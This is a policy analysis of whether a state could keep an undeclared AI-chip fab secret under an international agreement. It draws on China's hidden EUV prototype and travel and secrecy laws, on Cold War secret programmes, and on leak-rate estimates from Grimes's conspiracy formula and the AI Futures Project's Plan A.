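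Between them, the sources knew the city, the machine's purpose and condition, the origin of its parts and the official deadline. Compartmentation had not prevented them from learning the overall picture, perhaps because some were senior or helped to coordinate the work. If this much leaked about a hidden fab, inspectors would have ample grounds to ask for a visit.

The secret took a long time to leak, however. The government programme behind the work was six years old, but Reuters doesn't say when work in the laboratory began, so it's unclear from the report how long the secret lasted. The prototype was already running when ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. Fouquet may still be right about a machine good enough for commercial use, and foreign intelligence services may have known more than they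 said.

During a similar ten-month delay, the small hidden fab line estimated earlier could make about 60,000 usable processors, far more than it would take to break the strictest proposed limit on AI training.

Parts of the wider effort were public. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, led a team at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. A Changchun institute that worked on the prototype's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. An analyst could have inferred from this that China was working hard on EUV, but not that a machine was running in Shenzhen.

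The case is only a rough guide to hiding a fab. A fab should be harder to hide than a laboratory, because it needs steady supplies, shift workers and somewhere to send its chips, while a laboratory can work on one prototype for years without producing anything. But the people who spoke to Reuters described a project that broke no arms agreement. If it had, China would have had more reason to guard them closely, and they might have been more afraid to speak. One of them may also have wanted to advertise China's progress.

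### What has come out since

Potkin reported in July 2026 that the prototype was still years from production. In September, Stanciuc relayed a Financial Times report that China's leading DUV machine, an older type, used lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. This fits the earlier sources' account that the project was held back by its optics and depended on foreign parts.

In October 2026 Chinese companies began talking openly about EUV. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, then unveiled a prototype EUV light source. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, as Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's production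 machines use sources of 250 watts or more.

Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks the publicity may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Another points to the pressure on state-backed projects to show results. Both motives encourage people to reveal or exaggerate research, but they wouldn't apply to a fab prohibited by an agreement.

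### Limits on travel

China restricted foreign travel before the AI race began, and has recently extended the restrictions to private companies. The evidence ranges from published law to anonymous accounts of private instructions.

| Control | Date | Who it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers hold passports | For years | Senior managers of state firms, party officials, some academics | Widely reported practice |
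| Revised counter-espionage law | July 2023 | Everyone in China | Published law |
| Revised state-secrets law | May 2024 | People with access to state secrets | Published law |
| Advice to avoid the United States | Early 2025 | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press reports |
| Approval before foreign trips | 2026 | Selected AI staff at private firms | Anonymous sources (Bloomberg) |
| Exit bans for breaking technology rules | September 2026 | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
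| Approval for relatives' trips | September 2026 | Families of some AI and chip executives | Anonymous sources (Bloomberg) |

*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that public employees have also had their passports held for years. The 2025 advice to AI entrepreneurs did not go as far. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* gives the reported reasons: travellers might leak technical information, American companies might acquire valuable technology, and the United States might detain executives as leverage.

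By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. Selected founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission for any foreign trip, according to *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. Before that, some AI engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval. Bloomberg's sources could not say how widely the rule applied, and the ministry and companies did not respond to questions.

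That report concerned people who develop AI. A second Bloomberg report, on 28 September, also covered chip executives. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that relayed the report, some of their spouses and children now need approval even for short trips. The requirement isn't a blanket ban, and it may not apply to every restricted person's family. An engineer whose family is in China has a strong reason to come home and keep quiet, and the new requirement makes it harder for the whole family to leave together. It is unknown how far these restrictions extend to the process engineers who run fabs.

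The firmest evidence is the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in force since 15 September. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving if they break rules on exporting technology in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit. Article 6 normally requires the authorities to explain an exit ban in writing, but they need not tell the person if doing so could affect national security.

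Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, point out that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. They say the authorities are not allowed to stop people from leaving the country solely because of their job or employer. But they advise companies to take particular care with staff who research integrated circuits or AI. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg describes must rest on another law or on informal pressure.

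Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, was more worried about how China would apply the regulation. Chong told AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and that outsiders would understand the rule only after seeing cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). China had already used exit bans in a technology dispute. In March 2026 it reportedly stopped the head of Manus, an AI company that Meta was buying, from leaving. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control advice, thinks the regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis.

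Chinese employees of foreign companies are among the targets, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Thai news site RYT9. This could make a hidden fab harder to find, because field service engineers from foreign equipment makers visit many Chinese fabs. If they could no longer travel to head office, their employers would have fewer chances to ask them in person what they had seen.

### Secrecy law and the Ministry of State Security

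A revision of China's counter-espionage law that took effect on 1 July 2023 widened its focus from state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests. An engineer who mentions a fab's yield to a foreign analyst might therefore risk a spying charge even if the figure isn't classified. The law also allows the national security authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might endanger national security. They can do this without a previous offence, so the law could be one legal basis for the approvals in Bloomberg's reports.

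Under the revised state-secrets law, in force since 1 May 2024, people whose work gives them access to classified information need approval to go abroad. After they leave the job, the law restricts their travel and new employment for a set period. Reuters' sources said that the Shenzhen project was classified under national security, so its staff probably fall under these rules and could not move straight to a foreign competitor after resigning.

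The authorities can also close off an ordinary way of talking to outsiders. In spring 2023, state security officers raided Capvision, a consulting firm that arranged paid conversations between its clients and industry experts. State television said that a senior researcher at a large state-owned company had been sentenced to six years in prison for revealing secrets in such consultations. Foreign investors had used these services to learn about Chinese industry, and many engineers would have seen the calls as harmless extra income.

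The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, publicises such cases. It opened an account on the messaging app WeChat in August 2023 and called on all of society to join in counter-espionage. It runs a telephone hotline for tips, and under rules from 2022 informants can earn more than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for the most valuable reports. In March 2025 it publicised the death sentence given to a former engineer at a research institute, surnamed Liu, for selling secrets to a foreign intelligence agency.

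It is hard to tell how well this works, since the ministry chooses which cases to publish. The insiders in the Shenzhen case spoke to Reuters while the new laws were in force and the publicity campaign was running. The laws and the campaign may have kept others silent.

### Can an outsider learn anything from the controls?

If officials restrict travel according to the importance of people's work, a restriction on an engineer at an obscure company could suggest to a foreign intelligence service that the company is doing something important. Colleagues abroad might notice that the engineer had stopped coming to conferences, or that a family holiday had been cancelled. But the authorities don't have to disclose every exit ban, and people who never try to travel may not know they are under one.

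The clue also becomes weaker as the restrictions spread. In an invented example, a country has 10,000 senior chip engineers, of whom 130 work in a hidden fab, and 90% of those 130 need permission to travel. If 5% of the other engineers need it too, about one in five restricted engineers works in the fab. If half of the others need it, the share falls to about one in forty. A state could therefore hide its secret workforce by restricting many more people, but ambitious engineers may respond by moving abroad early in their careers, as Bloomberg noted.

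A sudden change in restrictions would be more informative than the number of them. If one company's etching and integration engineers all had to hand in their passports within a month, an analyst would have good reason to look at what the company was building. There might still be an ordinary explanation, such as fear that a foreign rival was about to hire them. Housing workers on site is a weaker sign, because many legal Chinese factories do it too.

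Taiwan and South Korea also restrict some of their engineers, though neither is suspected of running secret fabs. A 2022 amendment in Taiwan requires people who work on "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding to get approval before visiting mainland China. The requirement lasts for three years after they leave the work, and violators face fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about $64,000 to $320,000). Most TSMC engineers don't need approval because their projects don't receive that level of state funding. In 2021 Taiwan also told recruitment firms to remove advertisements for jobs in mainland China.

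South Korea relies more on contracts between companies and their staff. A 2022 law on strategic industries lets companies sign agreements with designated experts that limit their foreign employment, and ask the government for those experts' travel records if they fear a leak. Courts can also enforce ordinary non-compete agreements. In early 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK Hynix researcher who had worked on high-bandwidth memory to stop working for its rival Micron or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) a day. By then, less than five months of the researcher's two-year non-compete agreement remained.

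These rules slow the transfer of know-how to competitors, but they would do much less to keep a fab secret. A Taiwanese engineer who wanted to report one could travel with their family to most of the world without needing anyone's permission to leave.

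## How did earlier secret programmes keep tens of thousands of workers quiet?

Several governments have kept programmes with tens of thousands of workers out of the newspapers for years. Most of those workers didn't know what they were making, and patriotism, isolation or fear kept the others quiet. Keeping the programmes secret from rival states was harder, because a few well-placed insiders could tell them much of what they wanted to know.

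A programme can succeed at one kind of secrecy and fail at another, whether that is secrecy from the public, secrecy about the purpose of the work, or secrecy from other states. A state breaking an agreement on AI chips would mainly need to hide its fab from the other parties, who could demand an inspection even if the public had never heard of the site.

| Programme | Workforce | Hidden from the public? | Purpose hidden from workers? | Hidden from other states? |
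|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | 125,000 at peak | Yes, despite press leaks | From most | From Germany and Japan, but not the Soviet Union |
| Bletchley Park, 1939–45 | About 9,000 at peak | Until 1974 | From some | From Germany, but not the Soviet Union |
| Soviet closed nuclear cities, from 1946 | Tens of thousands, plus prisoners and soldiers | Largely, until the late 1980s | From some | The main sites no, the work inside often yes |
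| Biopreparat, 1973–92 | Over 30,000 | Until the early 1990s | From most | Its scale, until 1989 |

### The Manhattan Project

The American programme that built the first atomic bombs had 125,310 employees at its peak in mid-1944. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, though this figure may count people twice if they were hired twice. Construction crews at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost an average of 20% of their workers every month. So more than 300,000 people had probably left the project before the war ended, and most of them could have revealed little except that the government was building something enormous.

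*Security and the Manhattan Project*, published by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how extensively General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, used compartmentation. Employees worked in small teams that could not discuss each other's work. Managers split up blueprints so that nobody saw a whole plant, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one of the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, officials gave the staff a plausible but false account of the process and its product. According to the online history *The Manhattan Project*, many workers learned from radio reports about Hiroshima what they had been working on.

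Compartmentation slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, though he was one of its fiercest critics and his figure may be too high. Another physicist, Edward Condon, disliked the policy so much that he left Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, after a month. Compartmentation would probably slow a fab too, because engineers raise the yield by comparing problems across many steps.

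Security officers also policed ordinary conversation. From September 1943 they investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, as the Federation of American Scientists reported from the project's declassified official history. An employee who had talked usually got a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning. One inquiry traced sermons by clergymen in the South about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that some agents worked undercover, including one who spent over two years as a hotel clerk. But the official history attributed people's silence mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

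In June 1943 the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium, though compliance was voluntary. The project's own censors read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, and they let local papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print a little news because complete silence would have attracted attention. Stories still got out, and several Tennessee newspapers quoted an official who said the Oak Ridge site was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war.

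Wellerstein considers a newspaper article from March 1944 the worst leak. A Cleveland Press reporter on holiday in New Mexico heard local gossip and wrote an article that named Los Alamos and its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. It mentioned reports of huge explosions and a rumour about a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Groves considered having the reporter drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. Neither Germany nor Japan seems to have used the article, which Wellerstein attributes partly to luck. A modern analyst who can search millions of pages in seconds would be more likely to notice a story like that.

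### The Soviet sources inside the project

No German or Japanese spy is known to have got into the Manhattan Project. But the Soviet Union heard about British and American plans for a bomb in September 1941, before the project formally existed, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The likely source was John Cairncross, a British official. The censorship of fission research was also a clue. A young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on the subject, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

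The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, who passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist there, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at the laboratory, sent information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. None of the three knew that the others were spying. Information from these and other spies probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

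Counterintelligence officers caught several other Soviet contacts during the war, and the project's internal history concluded that they had stopped any substantial loss of information. It took decades to learn how wrong that was. In November 2007, Vladimir Putin publicly identified George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent who had worked at Oak Ridge, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*. A fourth spy at Los Alamos, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, according to Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*. There may have been others, since a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York in 1944, and Soviet intelligence never identified them.

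Five known spies among 485,000 people is about one in 100,000. But four of the five worked at Los Alamos, which had only a few thousand staff, so the rate there was closer to one in a thousand. The workforce average is therefore a poor guide to the danger, which is greatest among people who understand the whole product. In a fab, those would be the process integration engineers.

The Soviet Union wanted to copy the bomb, so it needed technical detail. A state checking an agreement would need much less, perhaps only an address and a believable reason to visit. But the Soviet Union was spying on an open society where many educated people sympathised with communism, and OSTI notes that most of its atomic sources volunteered. During the same war, neither the American nor the British secret service had any agents in Moscow. Soviet spies' success in America therefore doesn't show that American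 spies would do as well in China.

Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, stayed secret from the public for much longer, until a former intelligence officer published a book about it in 1974. Most of its roughly 9,000 staff said nothing to their families for decades. The government had good reason to insist on silence after the war, because other countries still used similar cipher machines. But Cairncross also worked there, in 1942 and 1943, and gave deciphered German messages to Soviet intelligence, so the Soviets knew about Bletchley some thirty years before most British people did.

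### The closed nuclear cities

After the war the Soviet Union put its main nuclear weapons plants in ten closed cities, most of them in the Urals and western Siberia, and left them off its maps. Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that the security services controlled almost every contact between the cities' residents and the outside world. New arrivals promised not to reveal anything that might help someone find the city, including the names of nearby rivers. Censors read all the mail, and the rules banned personal telephone calls to the outside.

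At first, residents could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency, and security officers checked how long each trip lasted. By 1954 selected workers could go away on holiday, but those willing to stay received a bonus of half a month's pay. In 1957 all residents got passes for day trips. Each city also had an outer zone where visitors could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms.

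The Manhattan Project could let its builders go home because they knew so little, but the Soviet Union tried to keep its builders from ever meeting anyone who would be interested in their work. Prisoners did much of the building, and more than 20,000 of them were working at Ozersk, the first Soviet plutonium site, in late 1947. The security service avoided using prisoners who were due for release within three years. When construction ended, it sent the prisoners to the remote Vorkuta camps to finish their sentences, and then to the far north or Central Asia. Soldiers who had worked on the sites signed 25-year secrecy agreements, and the security service had orders to hire them for other special projects.

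German and Austrian specialists were harder to keep quiet because most of them would eventually go home. The Soviet authorities kept the Germans away from direct weapons work and made them wait two years before repatriation, but the Germans still gave the West much of its early information about the sites and the people in charge. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, by the CIA's Lowenhaupt, describes how analysts combined traces of these scientists with other scraps of evidence. The agency also had a report from someone who had helped build a secret plutonium plant in Siberia, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

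By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet site that made plutonium or highly enriched uranium, thanks more to spy planes and satellites than to informants. But photographs showed little of what went on inside. The Soviet Union opened a pilot centrifuge plant at the closed city of Novouralsk in 1957 and had a full industrial plant running there by 1964. Yet in a July 1964 estimate, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges, which are far more efficient than the older method.

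Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the centrifuges in the Soviet Union, patented the design after he returned to the West. Soviet officials regarded this as theft but did not object, because a complaint would have revealed their interest in the technology. They hid its industrial use for over thirty years.

The centrifuges are like a forbidden process run in a fab that foreigners already know about. A small hidden line in an ordinary industrial hall would be more like the Soviet factories that made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. Bukharin thinks the CIA may not have known about some of these factories in the 1960s, even though they were in large cities such as Moscow and Novosibirsk, because the buildings had no distinctive features.

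### Biopreparat

The best precedent for a fab that breaks an agreement is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons and took effect in March 1975. Around the time of the signing, Soviet leaders secretly decided to expand their programme. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, it had five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover. Many of the civilian sites belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical enterprise.

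Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later estimated that it had more than 30,000 staff and that the whole programme had about 60,000. Biopreparat also did genuine medical work, and only 1,000 to 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Every secret activity had a "legend", a cover story that gave it a peaceful or defensive purpose. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) gives the example of work on a dangerous virus, which officials would explain as vaccine development. A regional official who asked what a Biopreparat institute was doing would be told that it was researching defences against biological attack, which also explained the secrecy. Scientists in the real defensive programme knew nothing about the offensive one, except possibly some institute directors.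 Most people in the offensive programme didn't know the ultimate purpose of their work either.

Even the head of a laboratory could join a secret programme without knowing its purpose. In 1974 the defence ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in Leningrad, a laboratory with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly to help Soviet microbiology catch up with the West. He realised what the laboratory was for only after it was running, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001).

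Western governments had suspicions. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and the United States soon asked whether the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was hard to disprove, partly because the convention had no inspectors and equipment for growing bacteria can make either vaccines or weapons.

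In October 1989, during a trip to France, Pasechnik asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. His information indicated that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The British government debriefed him in secret for several years, and the public learned his name and story only in 1994. Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992. He had run one of the largest Soviet production plants for these weapons, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, so he could describe how the Soviet Union planned to make them in bulk.

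Pasechnik's evidence was not enough to end the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to open the sites, and a joint team visited four of them in 1991. The team found scrubbed laboratories and officials who denied everything, according to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, which relays a 1998 New Yorker article. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and admitted that the work had broken the convention. Later Russian officials again denied this.

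Much of the Soviet biological weapons programme remains secret even now. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that nearly everything outsiders know comes from people on the civilian side. They weren't cleared to know about decisions at the top, though they picked up some information from military colleagues in relaxed moments. None of the officers who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

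Biopreparat resembles a treaty-breaking fab more closely than the atomic projects do because it operated in peacetime, broke a promise to particular rivals and hid inside a legal industry. A fab could use a similar cover story, claiming that it makes permitted chips for cars and needs secrecy to protect trade secrets or military orders. It is unclear how many engineers would believe this, since some would know which process generation they were running.

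The case shows that a large secret can stay hidden for years, since Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the convention came into force. It is also some evidence for the value of human sources, because foreign governments learned far more from one senior insider than from years of watching the buildings. A hidden fab might be caught sooner, because most draft AI agreements provide for inspections and the other parties could act on a tip instead of waiting for proof.

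### War, ideology and isolation today

The Manhattan Project had to stay secret for about three years, during a war that most of its workers supported, whereas a hidden fab would have to stay secret for as long as the agreement lasted. Its managers could still appeal to patriotism, since many Chinese engineers probably see American export controls as an attack on their country. The Chinese government could also keep the fab out of the domestic press more easily than the American censors could, since it does not depend on editors' goodwill as they did. Over a decade or more, though, people retire, fall out with their managers or change their minds about the work.

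Bukharin writes that genuine patriotism, as well as fear, kept Soviet nuclear workers quiet. But Moscow's best sources at Los Alamos spied because they believed in communism. No obvious equivalent today would lead large numbers of Chinese engineers to volunteer for American intelligence. An engineer who thought secret AI development was dangerous for everyone might have a reason to talk, but nobody knows how common that view would be inside a hidden fab.

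Isolation would be the hardest method for a chip industry to copy on a large scale. Soviet plutonium engineers could not apply for jobs abroad, but chip process engineers have skills that companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States will pay for. They often have former colleagues there who would notice a long silence. Advanced fabs still depend on foreign machines and spare parts, so somebody at the site or its cover company has to deal with outsiders.

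But a small hidden line would have fewer people to isolate. A state could house 330 workers in one guarded compound and pay them well enough that few wanted to leave, much as the closed cities paid people to spend their holidays at home. Operating staff at Oak Ridge left at an average rate of 6.6% a month, which in a fab of 330 would create about 260 former employees a year. At TSMC's 2025 turnover rate, there would be about ten, few enough for a security service to watch them all.

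## How likely is it that one worker among thousands talks?

Suppose each person who knows about a hidden fab has a four-in-a-million chance of exposing it in any year. A fab with 3,000 staff would then have about a 6% chance of exposure over five years. If each person's yearly chance were ten times higher, the fab's five-year risk would be about 44%. Whether thousands of people can keep a secret therefore depends on a leak rate that nobody knows well.

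People who write about AI agreements mostly discuss this question without estimating how often workers talk. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large secret effort, but perhaps not one with only a few researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten see whistleblower programmes as a complement to other ways of finding hidden data centres, and add that public information is a poor guide to what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all these methods.

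### Grimes's formula

The best-known attempt at a number comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes, a researcher at Oxford, wanted to know whether the enormous conspiracies that some people believe in, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. His formula for the chance that a secret has come out after t years is:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

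N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody exposes it that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which Grimes uses as the yearly rate of exposure. He assumes that exposures happen independently and at random. The formula leaves out discovery by outsiders, for example by satellite.

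Grimes makes a small error by treating the chance of at least one leak in a year as the expected number of leaks, which caps the rate at one a year however many people know. For a faked moon landing, using NASA's peak workforce of 411,000, he gets a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. Without the cap, it would take 1.8 years. The cap makes little difference for a workforce the size of a fab's.

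A worse mistake affected secrets known to a changing number of people. Grimes had multiplied the whole elapsed time by the current rate, so the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died, even though the real chance cannot. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* relayed a complaint about a basic error at the start of the paper, which was probably this one. Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) adds up the rate over time instead. The formula for a constant number of people, N, is unaffected, as are the results that use it.

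The corrected version matters for a fab because former employees can still reveal what they know. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a hidden line with 330 staff and no turnover would have a 0.7% chance of exposure in five years. If staff left and were replaced at Oak Ridge's wartime rate, which for this line would be about 260 people a year, the chance would be 2%.

### Where four in a million comes from

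Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, then solved the formula for p.

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
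| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately overestimated the number of people involved, because a larger N gives a lower p and he wanted the estimates to favor the conspirators. The 30,000 figure for PRISM is the whole staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 1,000 knew, p would be about 123 in a million. For Tuskegee, where government doctors left men with syphilis untreated, Grimes used the recent number of officers in the entire US Public Health Service.

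The starting dates are debatable too. Grimes counts the FBI scandal from 1992, when the chemist Frederic Whitehurst was already complaining to his superiors about the laboratory's methods. Counting from the laboratory's founding in 1932 would cut p to 21 in a million. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters before the matter became public, so an insider can talk for years without the public finding out.

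One scandal gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate, even if N and t are known exactly. If leaks are random, a single six-year wait for a leak among 30,000 people is consistent with any p between about 0.14 and 20 in a million, at 95% confidence.

### The formula applied to a fab

The table shows the chance of exposure within five years, depending on how many people know the secret. The number in the middle row is close to the staff of a commercial fab, and 30,000 people might cover a whole secret supply chain.

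| People who know | p = 4.09 per million | p = 40.9 per million | p = 245 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0.7% | 6% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 44% | 93% |
| 30,000 | 44% | 97% | 99% |

Grimes calculates that, at the lowest leak rate, at most 2,521 people can keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure. A commercial fab employs about that many people. The small hidden line, with stable staff, would take 38 years to reach a 5% chance of exposure.

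Grimes's lowest p is a rate per NSA employee, whether or not they knew the secret. Applying it to a fab means counting all the staff, including technicians who think the fab is legal. Counting only the few dozen people who know the fab is undeclared would require a rate per informed person, which must be higher. Using the low rate with the small number makes the secret look far safer than the evidence supports.

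### Why the true rate could be very different

Grimes used only secrets that came out. He accepts that this may make his p too high, but thinks his generous assumptions more than compensate, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. That reply is weak because Watergate is also a secret that came out. If, for every PRISM, nine other programmes of the same size ran for six years and never leaked, the rate across all ten would be a tenth of PRISM's. Nobody knows whether the right number is zero, nine or ninety. The philosopher Hagen makes this objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, arguing that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed and that Grimes's paper is too flawed to show that they usually fail.

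Workers also don't decide independently whether to talk, because those in one fab share the same managers, pay and guards. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper with the corrected formula, still assumes independence. Suppose that half of all secret fabs are run so well that nobody ever talks, and the other half so badly that p is 82 in a million. The average is still 41 in a million, but the chance of catching a fab with 3,000 staff within five years falls from 44% to 33%, and a larger workforce doesn't make the well-run fabs any easier to catch.

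The three scandals are a poor match for a Chinese fab in other ways. All happened in a country with a free press, and all involved the government wronging or spying on ordinary people, which gave insiders a strong moral reason to speak. Chinese engineers would face prison or worse, and many might see nothing wrong with the fab. Fear should lower p, though it does less to prevent accidents. Yet insiders in the Shenzhen EUV project did talk to reporters. If that six-year-old programme had 3,000 engineers, Grimes's method gives a p of 41 in a million, ten times his lowest figure. This is another case that was exposed, and the 3,000 is a guess, but it suggests that Chinese secrecy law hasn't pushed the rate close to zero.

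Even a few foreign recruits could greatly raise the chance of exposure. In an invented example, a fab of 3,000 workers adds 50 foreign engineers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling someone at home. The chance of exposure over five years rises from 6% to about 26%. A state that could run the fab without those engineers would have a good reason not to hire them.

### Telling the public and telling a rival

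Grimes's p covers exposure that ends a conspiracy, and in his three cases that meant the public found out. A party to an agreement on chips would need only a private report to its intelligence service to learn of secret fabrication. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, call human intelligence the surest way to locate a secret store of undeclared nuclear weapons or material. Their examples include public disclosures, such as Mordechai Vanunu's account of Israel's nuclear work, and private ones, such as those by the Soviet Union's sources in the Manhattan Project.

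One simple way to update both rates with the historical programmes is to treat Grimes's four in a million as one exposure in 250,000 person-years, then add each programme's exposures and person-years to the totals. The person-years below are peak staff multiplied by years, so they are overstated in the same way as Grimes's.

| Evidence | Person-years | Public exposures | Known sources for a rival |
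|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 250,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Manhattan Project (3 years) | 375,000 | 0 | 5 |
| Bletchley Park (35 years) | 315,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Biopreparat, to 1989 (14 years) | 420,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1,360,000 | 2 | 8 |

The rate of public exposure falls to about 1.5 in a million, and the rate of reports to a rival rises to about 5.9 in a million. Over five years, a fab with 3,000 staff would have a 2% chance of public exposure and an 8% chance of someone telling a rival. Counting the Cleveland newspaper story about Los Alamos as an exposure would raise the public rate to 2.2 in a million.

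These rates are rough. The list includes only programmes that historians know about, and the last column leaves out any spy who was never found. Grimes's cases, which are the starting point, also don't measure how often people tell a rival. But the gap between the two columns is probably real.

The rate was far higher at Los Alamos, where four of the five Soviet spies worked. If the laboratory had 3,000 staff for two years, the rate was about 670 in a million a year. At that rate, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the roughly 130 engineers on a small hidden line would become a source for a rival within five years. At the average rate of 5.9 in a million a year, applied to all 330 staff, the chance is 1%. Both estimates are based largely on the same wartime project. The 34% figure is probably too high for China today, since ideology drove the Los Alamos spies. The 1% figure is probably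 too low because the average rate includes construction crews as well as engineers.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

A more recent set of numbers accompanies *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to audit each other's chips and delay the creation of superintelligence until 2040.

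The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's AI computing power (80% range: 0.1% to 1.4%) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, when the world has some 200 million. Team members had different intuitions about secret projects, and they consider this part of their work very uncertain.

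The 0.5% is an estimate of finished chips that China hides before the agreement starts, not the odds that workers in a secret fab keep quiet. The plan handles new chips by sending auditors to the factories. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, calls this step "easy" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), because only a few factories can make AI chips and all of them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. That assumes the list of factories is complete, which is reasonable for the first year or two of an agreement but much less safe over the fourteen years the plan is meant to cover.

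The group's estimate of detection also covers more than leaks. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team wrote that a secret project would have a hard time staying undetected, and gave it around a 10% chance of reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The remaining 90% includes both cases where the project is found and cases where it has too few chips to get there. According to the same comment, it would have about thirty times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. A co-author puts the wider risk, that a secret project overtakes the agreement or forces the other parties to act, at about 20%.

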